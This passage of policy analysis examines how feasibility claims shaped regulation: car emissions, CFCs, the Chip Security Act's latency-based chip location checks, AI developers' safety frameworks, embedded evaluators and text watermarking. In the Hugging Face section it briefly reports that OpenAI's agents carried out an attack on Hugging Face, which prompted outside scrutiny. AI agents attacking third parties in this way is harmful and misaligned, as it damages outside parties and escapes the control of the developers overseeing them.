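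The law probably did more to advance the technology than any demonstration did to get the law passed. In the 11 months between the EPA's two decisions, the number of General Motors cars that had met the limits over 50,000 miles rose from zero to three. Honda had begun its research before Congress acted, however, so its engine was not entirely a result of the law.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. These chemicals destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American company and the largest producer, began looking for substitutes after scientists identified the danger in 1974. It cut back this research around 1980, when new restrictions seemed unlikely.

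In 1986 DuPont said it could produce substitutes for CFCs within about five years if regulation created a market for them, and that September it announced support for international limits on CFCs. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, in which industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In early March 1988 DuPont still refused when three US senators asked it to stop making CFCs, but later that month it announced that it would stop.

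New science best explains the timing of that last change. In mid-March, a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. No new substitute appeared in those three weeks, and commercial advantage did not suddenly change, although it may explain why DuPont was willing to accept limits at all.

Puller reports that smaller producers had entered the CFC market and pushed prices down. DuPont and the British company ICI invested heavily in substitutes, and DuPont alone spent more than $400 million. Smaller producers were far behind. A worldwide ban would therefore raise rivals' costs much more than DuPont's and move customers to a market with fewer competitors. The head of the United Nations Environment Programme said that the negotiations were "all who was going to gain an edge over who". He was well placed to know that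 companies were competing for an advantage, but his remark doesn't show that DuPont changed its position to get one.

The two explanations are compatible. The science made a strict rule more likely, and a company that expects such a rule has good reason to want one that is harder for its competitors to meet. Puller cites a newspaper headline that similarly linked record-low ozone readings to DuPont's later decision to speed up its phase-out.

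DuPont's statement that it could make substitutes was an important demonstration of feasibility because DuPont was the company best placed to deny it. But the statement was conditional on regulation. Without a rule, few customers would pay more for a substitute, so DuPont had little reason to develop one. A government that had waited for a finished product before regulating might have waited a long time.

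The Montreal Protocol required governments to review its limits regularly, and from 1989 panels of specialists advised them on which uses of CFCs could end and how soon. Many of the specialists worked for companies that used CFCs, in industries such as electronics and refrigeration. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson, who studies environmental policy, argues that these panels did much to speed up the phase-out. They gave governments technical advice that was hard to dismiss, and their members helped one another solve problems as they worked. In 1990, governments agreed to end production of the main CFCs in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

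Evidence of ozone loss was also growing during those years, and governments might have tightened the treaty without the panels. But they could not have learned from that evidence what deadline industry could meet, so the panels probably influenced the schedule more than the decision to end production. The panels could also draw on people from companies that used the chemicals, who had inside knowledge and less reason than the producers to call the chemicals irreplaceable.

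### Making companies reveal what they know

When a company makes a claim about feasibility, a regulator should first ask what the company would gain from being believed. The converter makers were persuasive because they testified against their own interest. A company that says a strict rule is workable, as Honda, Unocal and DuPont did, may be right about its own costs and still expect the rule to hurt its rivals. The regulator should then ask what competitors would have to pay, including any royalties. For an AI rule, that could mean asking a developer that offers a monitoring tool whether it will license the tool to others, and on what terms.

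Companies have more reason to disclose what they know once a rule is law. While lawmakers are still deciding whether to act, a company that dislikes the rule can help defeat it by saying nothing. Once there is a deadline and the company has to justify any delay, it has to produce test results that others can examine. The EPA obtained most of its data on 500 vehicles because the companies were applying for a suspension or because it had subpoenaed them. The burden of proof can also shift to the regulator during a dispute, as it did when the court required the EPA to defend its prediction. A regulator without its own engineers, or without access to a rival's results, will find it hard to defend a prediction.

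Putting the burden on companies also works only if they believe the government will enforce the deadline. The D.C. Circuit observed that the EPA had the theoretical power to shut down the car industry but would undoubtedly never use it. A government that sees its frontier developers as essential to competing with China would have the same difficulty making them believe it would keep their models off the market. A smaller penalty, such as a fee for each month of delay, might be more believable. It would also let the government relax a deadline without treating the slowest company the same as one that had prepared.

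## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over whether chips can be located

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can route them through other countries. They usually use a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia to import the chips legally, relabel them and ship them to China, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Location verification means checking which country a chip is in after its sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress since May 2025, would require these checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The chip industry's main lobby group called the bill's requirements potentially infeasible, but by December 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had told some of its customers to adopt similar checks.

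### Measuring distance by delay

Satellite positioning is a poor way to find a smuggled chip. The signals are often too weak to get inside a data centre, and a smuggler can fake them with about $200 of equipment. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 comparison of the alternatives by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), favours measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message.

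A server at a known place sends the chip a newly generated random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is new, the reply could not have been recorded in advance. The server times the round trip, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia, and a server in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, sends it a signal and times the reply. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Even at the speed of light in empty space, about 300 km per millisecond, the chip could be no more than 1,500 km away. A reply from Hainan would take at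 least 19 milliseconds through fibre. A smuggler there can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner.

A slow reply proves much less, because congestion or an indirect route might have delayed it. If the reply from a chip in a permitted location took 25 milliseconds, the server could no longer rule out Hainan. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, but it also has to be fairly close to the chip. A verifier could get a tighter estimate by assuming that messages travel at the internet's usual speed, but IAPS warns that a smuggler could defeat this estimate with a private fibre line, which carries signals faster than the congested public network. For this reason, IAPS thinks it is much easier to show that a chip is outside a forbidden country than to find exactly where it is. The check is least useful near a border, where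 a small extra delay is enough to leave the chip's country in doubt.

A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could install it in another device in Malaysia, which would answer location checks in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

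IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme to catch smuggling would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a larger IAPS estimate, in which 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each a year would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. At that price, $1 million would pay for ten servers for four years, so the lower figure only makes sense for a small network or one that uses existing servers. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used servers from Google's cloud service. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that carrying out the bill would require $12 million in federal spending up to 2031. None of these sums is large enough to explain much of the opposition.

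### From bill to defence act

The Act's sponsors introduced it without waiting for a prototype. Reuters had already reported that the technology to locate chips existed, although few companies used it, and that Google tracked its own AI chips for security. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group of House members followed on 15 May, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

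In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks. The same month, trade associations including the Semiconductor Industry Association urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to have the technology reviewed before passing a law. Later that year, Transformer reported on the H100 demonstration.

In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built and privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country its chips were in, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the software estimated location from the delay in messages to Nvidia's own servers, and that customers could choose whether to install it. Nvidia named the product Fleet Intelligence.

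The industry's public position did not change. The president of the Semiconductor Industry Association objected to mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* of 3 March 2026. Nvidia is a member of the association.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March, probably by 42 to 0. Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor in the House, announced that count, and FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*, lists it as a recorded vote. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which produces no count, but committees often hold a voice vote and then a recorded one on the same bill. The committee's own announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), gives no figures.

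Congress then took up the Act as part of the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies specialising in AI to use Fleet Intelligence. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott became the last negotiator to agree to include the Act, according to unnamed people who spoke to the journalist Maggie Eastland. They said the negotiators had made minimal changes to it. In early December the Act was close to adoption, but Congress had not yet released or passed the final defence bill.

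### What Nvidia said it could do

In November, Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the House bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives saying in private technical discussions that of course they could locate the chips, according to Infobae's summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is workable, but Nvidia's products support his account. If he is right, the company kept quiet about what it could do while its trade association cast doubt on the technology, much as models of strategic disclosure predict. But the association also speaks for other chip companies, some of which may have found the task harder. The association made its March statement before the committee replaced the bill's original text, which required companies to fit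 chips with a security mechanism.

Foster's supporters and MIT Technology Review seem to disagree about whether Nvidia ever publicly admitted that chips can be located. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for it, quotes Nvidia as saying that software location checks were "technically feasible to develop". Infobae, drawing on MIT Technology Review, writes that Nvidia never publicly confirmed the sponsors' May 2025 claim that the necessary technology already existed.

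Both statements can be true, because a company can think software is feasible without having built it. The campaigners therefore overstate their evidence when they write that the industry "concedes feasibility". Their evidence doesn't show that Nvidia accepted the bill's deadline or thought the checks would withstand smugglers. Nvidia's confirmation in December 2025 is better evidence, because it concerned software the company had built. Nvidia publicly confirmed that it could estimate a chip's location, but it did not say whether the software would work against smuggling or confirm that it could comply with the Act.

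### What moved Congress

The bill was always meant to address smuggling, and later cases made it more urgent. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced it had shut down a ring that exported at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Amo. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme, and he pleaded not guilty, Fortune (2026) reported. The House committee voted a week after the indictment, and Bloomberg Government linked the vote to the case. In September, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, reported that restricted chips were still reaching China.

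It is harder to find a decision that the demonstrations changed. The sponsors already believed the technology existed. The committee's announcement quotes three Republicans, who talk about smuggling and China's military, and none of them mentions a prototype or Nvidia's software. This is only weak evidence that the demonstrations had no effect, because politicians seldom explain technical matters in a press release. The demonstrations may also have reassured members who would otherwise have accepted the industry's doubts.

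Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips. American authorities were investigating Megaspeed, which said it obeyed export law, over alleged smuggling to China. US intelligence reportedly identified her as a Chinese spy, which Beijing denied. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Profile's *Nvidia объявила об усилении контроля за использованием своих чипов*.

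Foster said that the scandal had increased his colleagues' support. But the Act was already in the Senate's version of the defence bill when its sponsors began citing the scandal, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported. The scandal may have stopped negotiators from removing the Act, but Democrats had also just won control of the House, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted the chip measures kept in.

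The year before, Nvidia had led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got a different chip bill removed from the defence act. That bill would have given American companies first claim on AI chips and required no tracking, so Nvidia did not need doubts about location checks to defeat it. In 2026, negotiators cleared the Chip Security Act together with two other bills, one restricting chip sales to China and the other sales of chipmaking equipment. Neither of these depends mainly on locating chips. If Congress had been waiting for proof that chips could be located, the Chip Security Act would probably have moved ahead of the other two. All three advanced together, which suggests a shared cause, such as hostility to China or Nvidia's loss of influence.

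Nvidia's own change of policy is clearer evidence. The company had confirmed nearly a year earlier that it had the software, but kept it optional for customers until Congress was about to question its chief executive. Political pressure seems to have changed that decision, although having the software ready let Nvidia respond within three weeks of the resignation, which fits Kingdon's account of political openings. Nvidia also had less revenue to lose by supporting export limits. It said in August that its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

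Nvidia's new requirement is narrower than the Act. It covers only some overseas cloud companies, and Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for those that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia can also drop the requirement when the pressure eases.

### How feasibility shaped the text

Questions of feasibility seem to have influenced what the Act requires more than whether Congress supported it. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Chip Security Act* (2025) directs the Commerce Department to require location checks "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Congress.wiki labels the same wording as the version introduced in the House, so the sponsors allowed for technical limits from the beginning and did not add the wording as a concession to the industry.

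Read literally, the phrase limits the first requirement to what works on the day the Act becomes law. A demonstration can therefore make the rule stricter if it happens before that day, but after that it can only influence revisions. The phrase also gives a company that dislikes tracking a reason to say little about its progress until Congress has voted.

The sponsors later gave companies more time and more ways to comply. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, dated 15 July 2025, sets out the main changes, and a later amendment, also published by the House, adds others.

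| Version | Deadline | Choice of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, May 2025 | Requirement in force within 180 days | Location checks, by techniques feasible at enactment |
| Draft, July 2025 | Requirement in force within one year | On-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, timed replies, or another method the department accepts |
| Later amendment | Proposed rules within 270 days | Methods may vary by region and company |

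The choice of methods answers one of the industry's better objections, that some data centres have no internet connection for security reasons. Chips there cannot send a timed reply, but an inspector can still count them. The July draft also says that the Act does not require a "kill switch" to disable a chip, or a location device built into the hardware. Those limits reduced the technical task to one that existing chips could do with new software.

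The wider choice of methods also weakens the case that the demonstrations made the Act possible. Audits and certificates need no new technology, so Congress could have required them without the demonstrations that timed replies from an H100. The demonstrations did give the Commerce Department a stronger method to choose. According to Infobae, MIT Technology Review called signals from the chip the hardest option to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, found in September 2026 that they were also the cheapest. But if companies can choose the method and prefer occasional audits, the stronger method may have little effect.

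Locating chips also would not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia whose chips pass every check. The Commerce Department has begun to restrict such rentals through separate rules. A government that found a smuggled chip under the Act could not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to check that they have a valid licence to operate.

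### Demanding proof at global scale

In their July 2025 letter, the trade associations wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before Congress required it. CAIS Action Fund called this a Catch-22, because the associations opposed deployment and then cited the lack of deployment as evidence that the technology would not work. Few chip companies would install tracking worldwide just to show that a law requiring it was practical, so if Congress had to wait for such proof, the companies could delay the law by doing nothing.

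Small demonstrations leave doubts about how well a location check would work at scale. Suppose a check wrongly fails one in every thousand chips that are where they should be. A test of 50 such chips would show no failures about 95 per cent of the time. Across a million exported chips, the same fault would produce about 1,000 false alarms in every round of checks, and investigators could miss real smuggling cases among them.

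A varied trial of a few thousand chips could find such a fault, without a million chips or global deployment. If 3,000 honest chips all pass, and their results are independent, one can be 95 per cent confident that the check wrongly fails fewer than one in a thousand. Chips in one building share a network connection, so their results are not independent, and the trial would have to cover many sites and countries. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia could settle much of the argument about reliability by publishing how often the software misplaces honest chips or fails to locate them.

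Giving a few chips to skilled attackers, as in Lucid's experiment, would be a better test of whether smugglers can defeat the checks than adding more chips to a pilot. Even 100,000 installations among willing customers would not settle the question, because they are an easy test, like the OpenMined pilot. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton concedes in a letter that "no tool is foolproof". A check that some smugglers can beat may still be worth requiring if it makes smuggling slower and more expensive.

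How much proof Congress should require also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as with the limits on car exhaust. The harm is probably smaller here because a chip company can revise or withdraw software. The Commerce Department could start with countries where smugglers are known to operate, measure false alarms there, and extend the rule if it worked. The amendment that lets methods vary by region would allow this. In 2024, IAPS suggested that companies start with the chips most at risk of diversion.

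A successful trial would not answer the objection that tracking would weaken foreign customers' trust. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that compulsory tracking would make buyers suspect American government control, even though companies may have good commercial reasons to locate their own chips. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that Beijing summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over location tracking and other alleged security risks. Better proof that the checks work would not reassure a buyer who objects to being tracked, and might drive that buyer to a Chinese supplier sooner. Whatever a trial found, Congress would have to weigh those lost sales against the chips it kept out of China.

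## Whether one AI developer's example changes what others do

Nvidia began requiring some customers to use its location software only when Congress was close to making such checks law. Anthropic has long hoped that AI companies will also adopt safeguards because a competitor has shown that it can afford them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that Anthropic has tried to prove that a developer can "build carefully and succeed commercially", so that its competitors will try to match it on safety. He calls this a race to the top.

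One developer's example could influence a rival by showing that a safeguard costs less than the rival thought, or by drawing away customers whom the rival then tries to win back by copying the safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs each of two companies $100 million a year, and customers worth $300 million a year will leave a company that lacks it for one that has it. The first company to adopt it gains a net $200 million a year. The second loses $300 million a year unless it spends $100 million to copy the safeguard, so it copies. Both companies end up $100 million a year worse off than before, but neither can gain by dropping the safeguard.

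If the second company wrongly believed that the safeguard would cost it $500 million, it would accept losing customers rather than adopt it, and seeing its competitor pay only $100 million would change its decision. But suppose customers find the safeguard annoying, and any company that adopts it alone loses $300 million of business. The first company then loses $400 million, including the $100 million cost of the safeguard, and its rival has a strong reason not to adopt it.

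The best evidence that one developer's example influences others would be a company adopting a safeguard soon after a competitor did, when it could have adopted it earlier and no new law or scare explained the change. It would count against the theory if companies copied only measures that required little sacrifice, or if a first mover gave up a safeguard because nobody followed. Publishing a policy like a competitor's takes little effort, so it is weak evidence that a company will change how it works or give up time or revenue that a less careful rival would keep.

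### Safety frameworks

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls the first of its kind. Anthropic promised to apply a stricter set of safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level, if a model became capable of, for example, helping people make biological weapons. It would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI.

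OpenAI published a trial version of its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) claims that its policy encouraged both companies to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The timing fits OpenAI fairly well. Google DeepMind's framework came eight months after Anthropic's policy, in the same month as a summit in Seoul where 16 companies promised to produce safety frameworks. Governments were seeking such promises from all the large developers at the time, so Google DeepMind might have published a framework anyway.

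Anthropic's example may also have influenced other companies through legislators. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But once a law requires a framework, a company that publishes one may be doing so only to comply.

There is also some evidence that companies copied a practice. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third safety level, which included programs called classifiers that scan users' requests and a model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic writes that the safeguards proved feasible at reasonable cost, and that some competitors have since introduced similar classifiers. This is close to what the theory predicts, because the safeguard was running in a commercial product before others adopted it. But the competitors' models were approaching the same dangerous abilities, so those companies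 had a reason to build classifiers whatever Anthropic did.

Companies that make the same promise can differ greatly in how well they keep it. Researchers scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they made to the White House starting in July 2023. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* gives an average score of 53 per cent. The seven that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged about 45 per cent.

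The scores also varied with the type of promise. Companies averaged 71 per cent on sharing safety research but only 17 per cent on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting weights. Anthropic scored highest, at 75 per cent, and the other 15 averaged about 13 per cent. These scores may be too low because companies keep some security measures secret. Even so, the wide gap between Anthropic and the rest suggests that few companies had followed its example on security, which is expensive and rarely visible to customers.

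### Promises that depend on rivals

Under its original policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, however, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably compared with the rival's.

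Critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025). Its conditions make it narrower than a general permission to match a careless competitor. But a company that promises only to be safer than its least careful rival can still lower its safeguards a long way if that rival has very few. The clause therefore allows one company's bad example to lower other companies' safeguards, the opposite of a race to the top.

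In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to take alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

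Anthropic gave three reasons why the old policy no longer worked. First, tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the company had a weak case for asking others to act. Second, governments had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for more capable models on its own. The research organisation RAND, for example, had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

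The last reason is technical feasibility. Anthropic had shown that its third level of safeguards was workable, and it kept those safeguards. It had not shown this for the higher levels, and it dropped its promise to pause until it could meet them. This obstacle might have stopped the company even if every competitor had been willing to follow. However, Anthropic would also benefit commercially from dropping the pledge, which is a reason to be cautious about its account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is basically giving up hard commitments and will instead release models when it persuades itself that the benefits exceed the risks. He still thinks dropping the promise openly is better than quietly breaking it later.

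Under its new policy, Anthropic still commits to measures aimed at meeting its stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This is how a company would behave in an assurance game. Better ways to verify what competitors are doing could provide that confidence and lead Anthropic to accept stricter safeguards under its existing policy.

Anthropic says it had not yet faced a situation in which its original policy would have required it to pause while others moved ahead. Competitors therefore never saw it make that sacrifice, or learned whether a company could do so and still prosper. The theory's most demanding prediction, that others would follow a company that slowed down, went untested.

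OpenAI came closer to testing it. In August 2026, after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, the company held up its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that offers career advice and writes about AI risk, calls the decision expensive and argues that such pauses will set companies back further in the future. A company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but the same pause might put it several months behind a rival that could leave all its research to AI systems. One short pause in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that a company could survive a longer one later.

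### Evaluators with desks and badges

In his September essay, Amodei made a new unilateral promise that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The Indian Express reported that they would have desks, access badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal a "great idea" and said his company would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

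Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits with government support, and that their governments then seek agreements with countries such as China. He did not offer to slow down alone, and the Indian Express reports his view that American companies should not slow unilaterally while Chinese developers are free to continue. Anthropic was therefore setting an example of openness, which carries some risk for a company but would hurt it much less than falling behind.

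On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive employee-level access. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings. Its other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

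OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe narrower arrangements than METR has at Anthropic.

| | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
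| METR at Anthropic, six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Agreed models, data and periods; only staff whom OpenAI has approved | Own conclusions; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence |
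| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, selected safety tests and past transcripts | Own report, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI; redactions on request |

Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR's work at OpenAI will begin with the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

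Restrictions on talking to staff may matter more than they seem to. An evaluator who can examine only agreed records is in much the same position as an inspector who can visit only declared sites. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders to find their blind spots. She also pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages.

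OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Apollo also got OpenAI to promise not to withhold data merely because it was unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

By early December, METR's team had been working inside Anthropic for about seven weeks. Transluce was due to start at OpenAI that month, and Apollo had given no starting date. OpenAI had copied part of the practice, on terms well short of what Altman had promised. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing a White House accord on independent evaluation, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports. A company can keep that promise without giving evaluators employee-like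 access, and none of these four appears to have announced such access.

Anthropic's terms also resulted partly from bargaining. Reuters reported in October that both companies had wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. CNA cited a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, METR published the conditions it wanted, including private interviews with staff and timely publication. An evaluator with a strong reputation can hold out for better terms, and a developer that wants to benefit from that reputation has some reason to grant them.

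### How much the Hugging Face incident explains

The July attack on Hugging Face gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to invite scrutiny. If each was reacting to the attack, OpenAI might have admitted evaluators even if Anthropic had not done so first.

Before July, Anthropic already wanted outside review. Its February policy required such review in certain circumstances, and the company was already running trials. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposed requiring frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Other companies had also given outsiders internal access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the raw text of their reasoning.

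Ongoing access like an employee's goes well beyond these arrangements, and the attack probably helped persuade Anthropic to offer it. Amodei cites the attack as one of two developments that convinced him AI companies must slow down. The other was AI systems' growing ability to build their successors, which had worried him since the summer. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

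The attack put more pressure on OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. In August, the company let two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigate on site for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones. But Altman promised employee-like access only on 12 September, in response to Amodei's essay, after OpenAI had disclosed the attack in July and the investigators had reported in August. Anthropic's example best explains when he made that promise and how much he offered.

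OpenAI's next steps fit the White House accord better. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that in September the company published principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication. In its November announcement, OpenAI said that the programme supported its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced the company to act, and California sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents the same week. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks that OpenAI deserves some credit because nobody was forcing it to act. He is right legally, because the accord is voluntary, but OpenAI was facing lawsuits and public alarm, so it was not choosing freely.

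OpenAI would probably have invited some outside assessors by the end of 2026 even without Anthropic's pledge, but the pledge gave critics a standard for judging the result. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly abandoning an "awkward overpromise", according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI had recently dismissed him, so he is not neutral, but his complaint about access matches Transluce's description of its own terms. OpenAI will also find it harder to call employee-like access unworkable while Anthropic provides it. Transluce expects to do a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. If OpenAI grants that access without another incident or a new law, Anthropic's example will be a more plausible explanation for that decision than it is for the November programme.

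Some doubt that a race to the top among a few companies is desirable. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan because a handful of powerful developers in one country would set standards for everybody. A company can sincerely favour a safeguard that its smaller competitors would struggle to afford, as with DuPont and its substitutes for CFCs. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution raised a different concern in the Los Angeles Times, that outside audits remain voluntary and under company control until companies settle and publish their commitments. Anthropic can still end its arrangement with METR, as it ended its pledge to pause.

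### A watermark that OpenAI kept back

OpenAI has also declined to use a safeguard it had already built, a watermark for text. Such a watermark uses a secret key to slightly change how a model chooses words, so that anyone with the key can later recognise the model's writing. In an invented example, the key marks half of the possible words at each point as favoured, and the model picks a favoured word 60 per cent of the time. A 400-word passage by the model would then contain about 240 favoured words, compared with about 200 in one by a person. A person's passage would contain 240 or more by chance less than once in 20,000 passages.

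Press reports in 2024 said that OpenAI's text watermark worked well in the company's own tests, but that the company had held it back partly because of how users might react. Technical feasibility was therefore not the main obstacle. If only OpenAI used a watermark, students and employees who want to hide their use of AI could switch to a competitor without one. OpenAI would lose some of these customers, and teachers would still receive unmarked AI-written essays.

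Amodei's theory assumes that a careful company can also succeed commercially. OpenAI's decision suggests it doubted this about the watermark, because many users would see it as a defect. The White House commitments included a promise to mark AI-generated sound and images, but not text. On that promise, Google scored 85 per cent, the highest of the 16 companies, while six scored zero and the average was 48 per cent, according to the EA Crux Project. A law requiring every developer to mark its text would remove much of the disadvantage of going first, but users could still switch to models they run on their own computers.

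## Laws that depend on what is technically feasible

Since August 2026, the European Union has required companies to mark the text, images, sound and video that their AI systems generate. Legislators passed this requirement in 2024, before anyone had shown that every kind of content could be marked reliably, so they made it depend on what is technically feasible. Other governments have either refused to act until the technology was ready or passed rules and left companies to work out how to comply.

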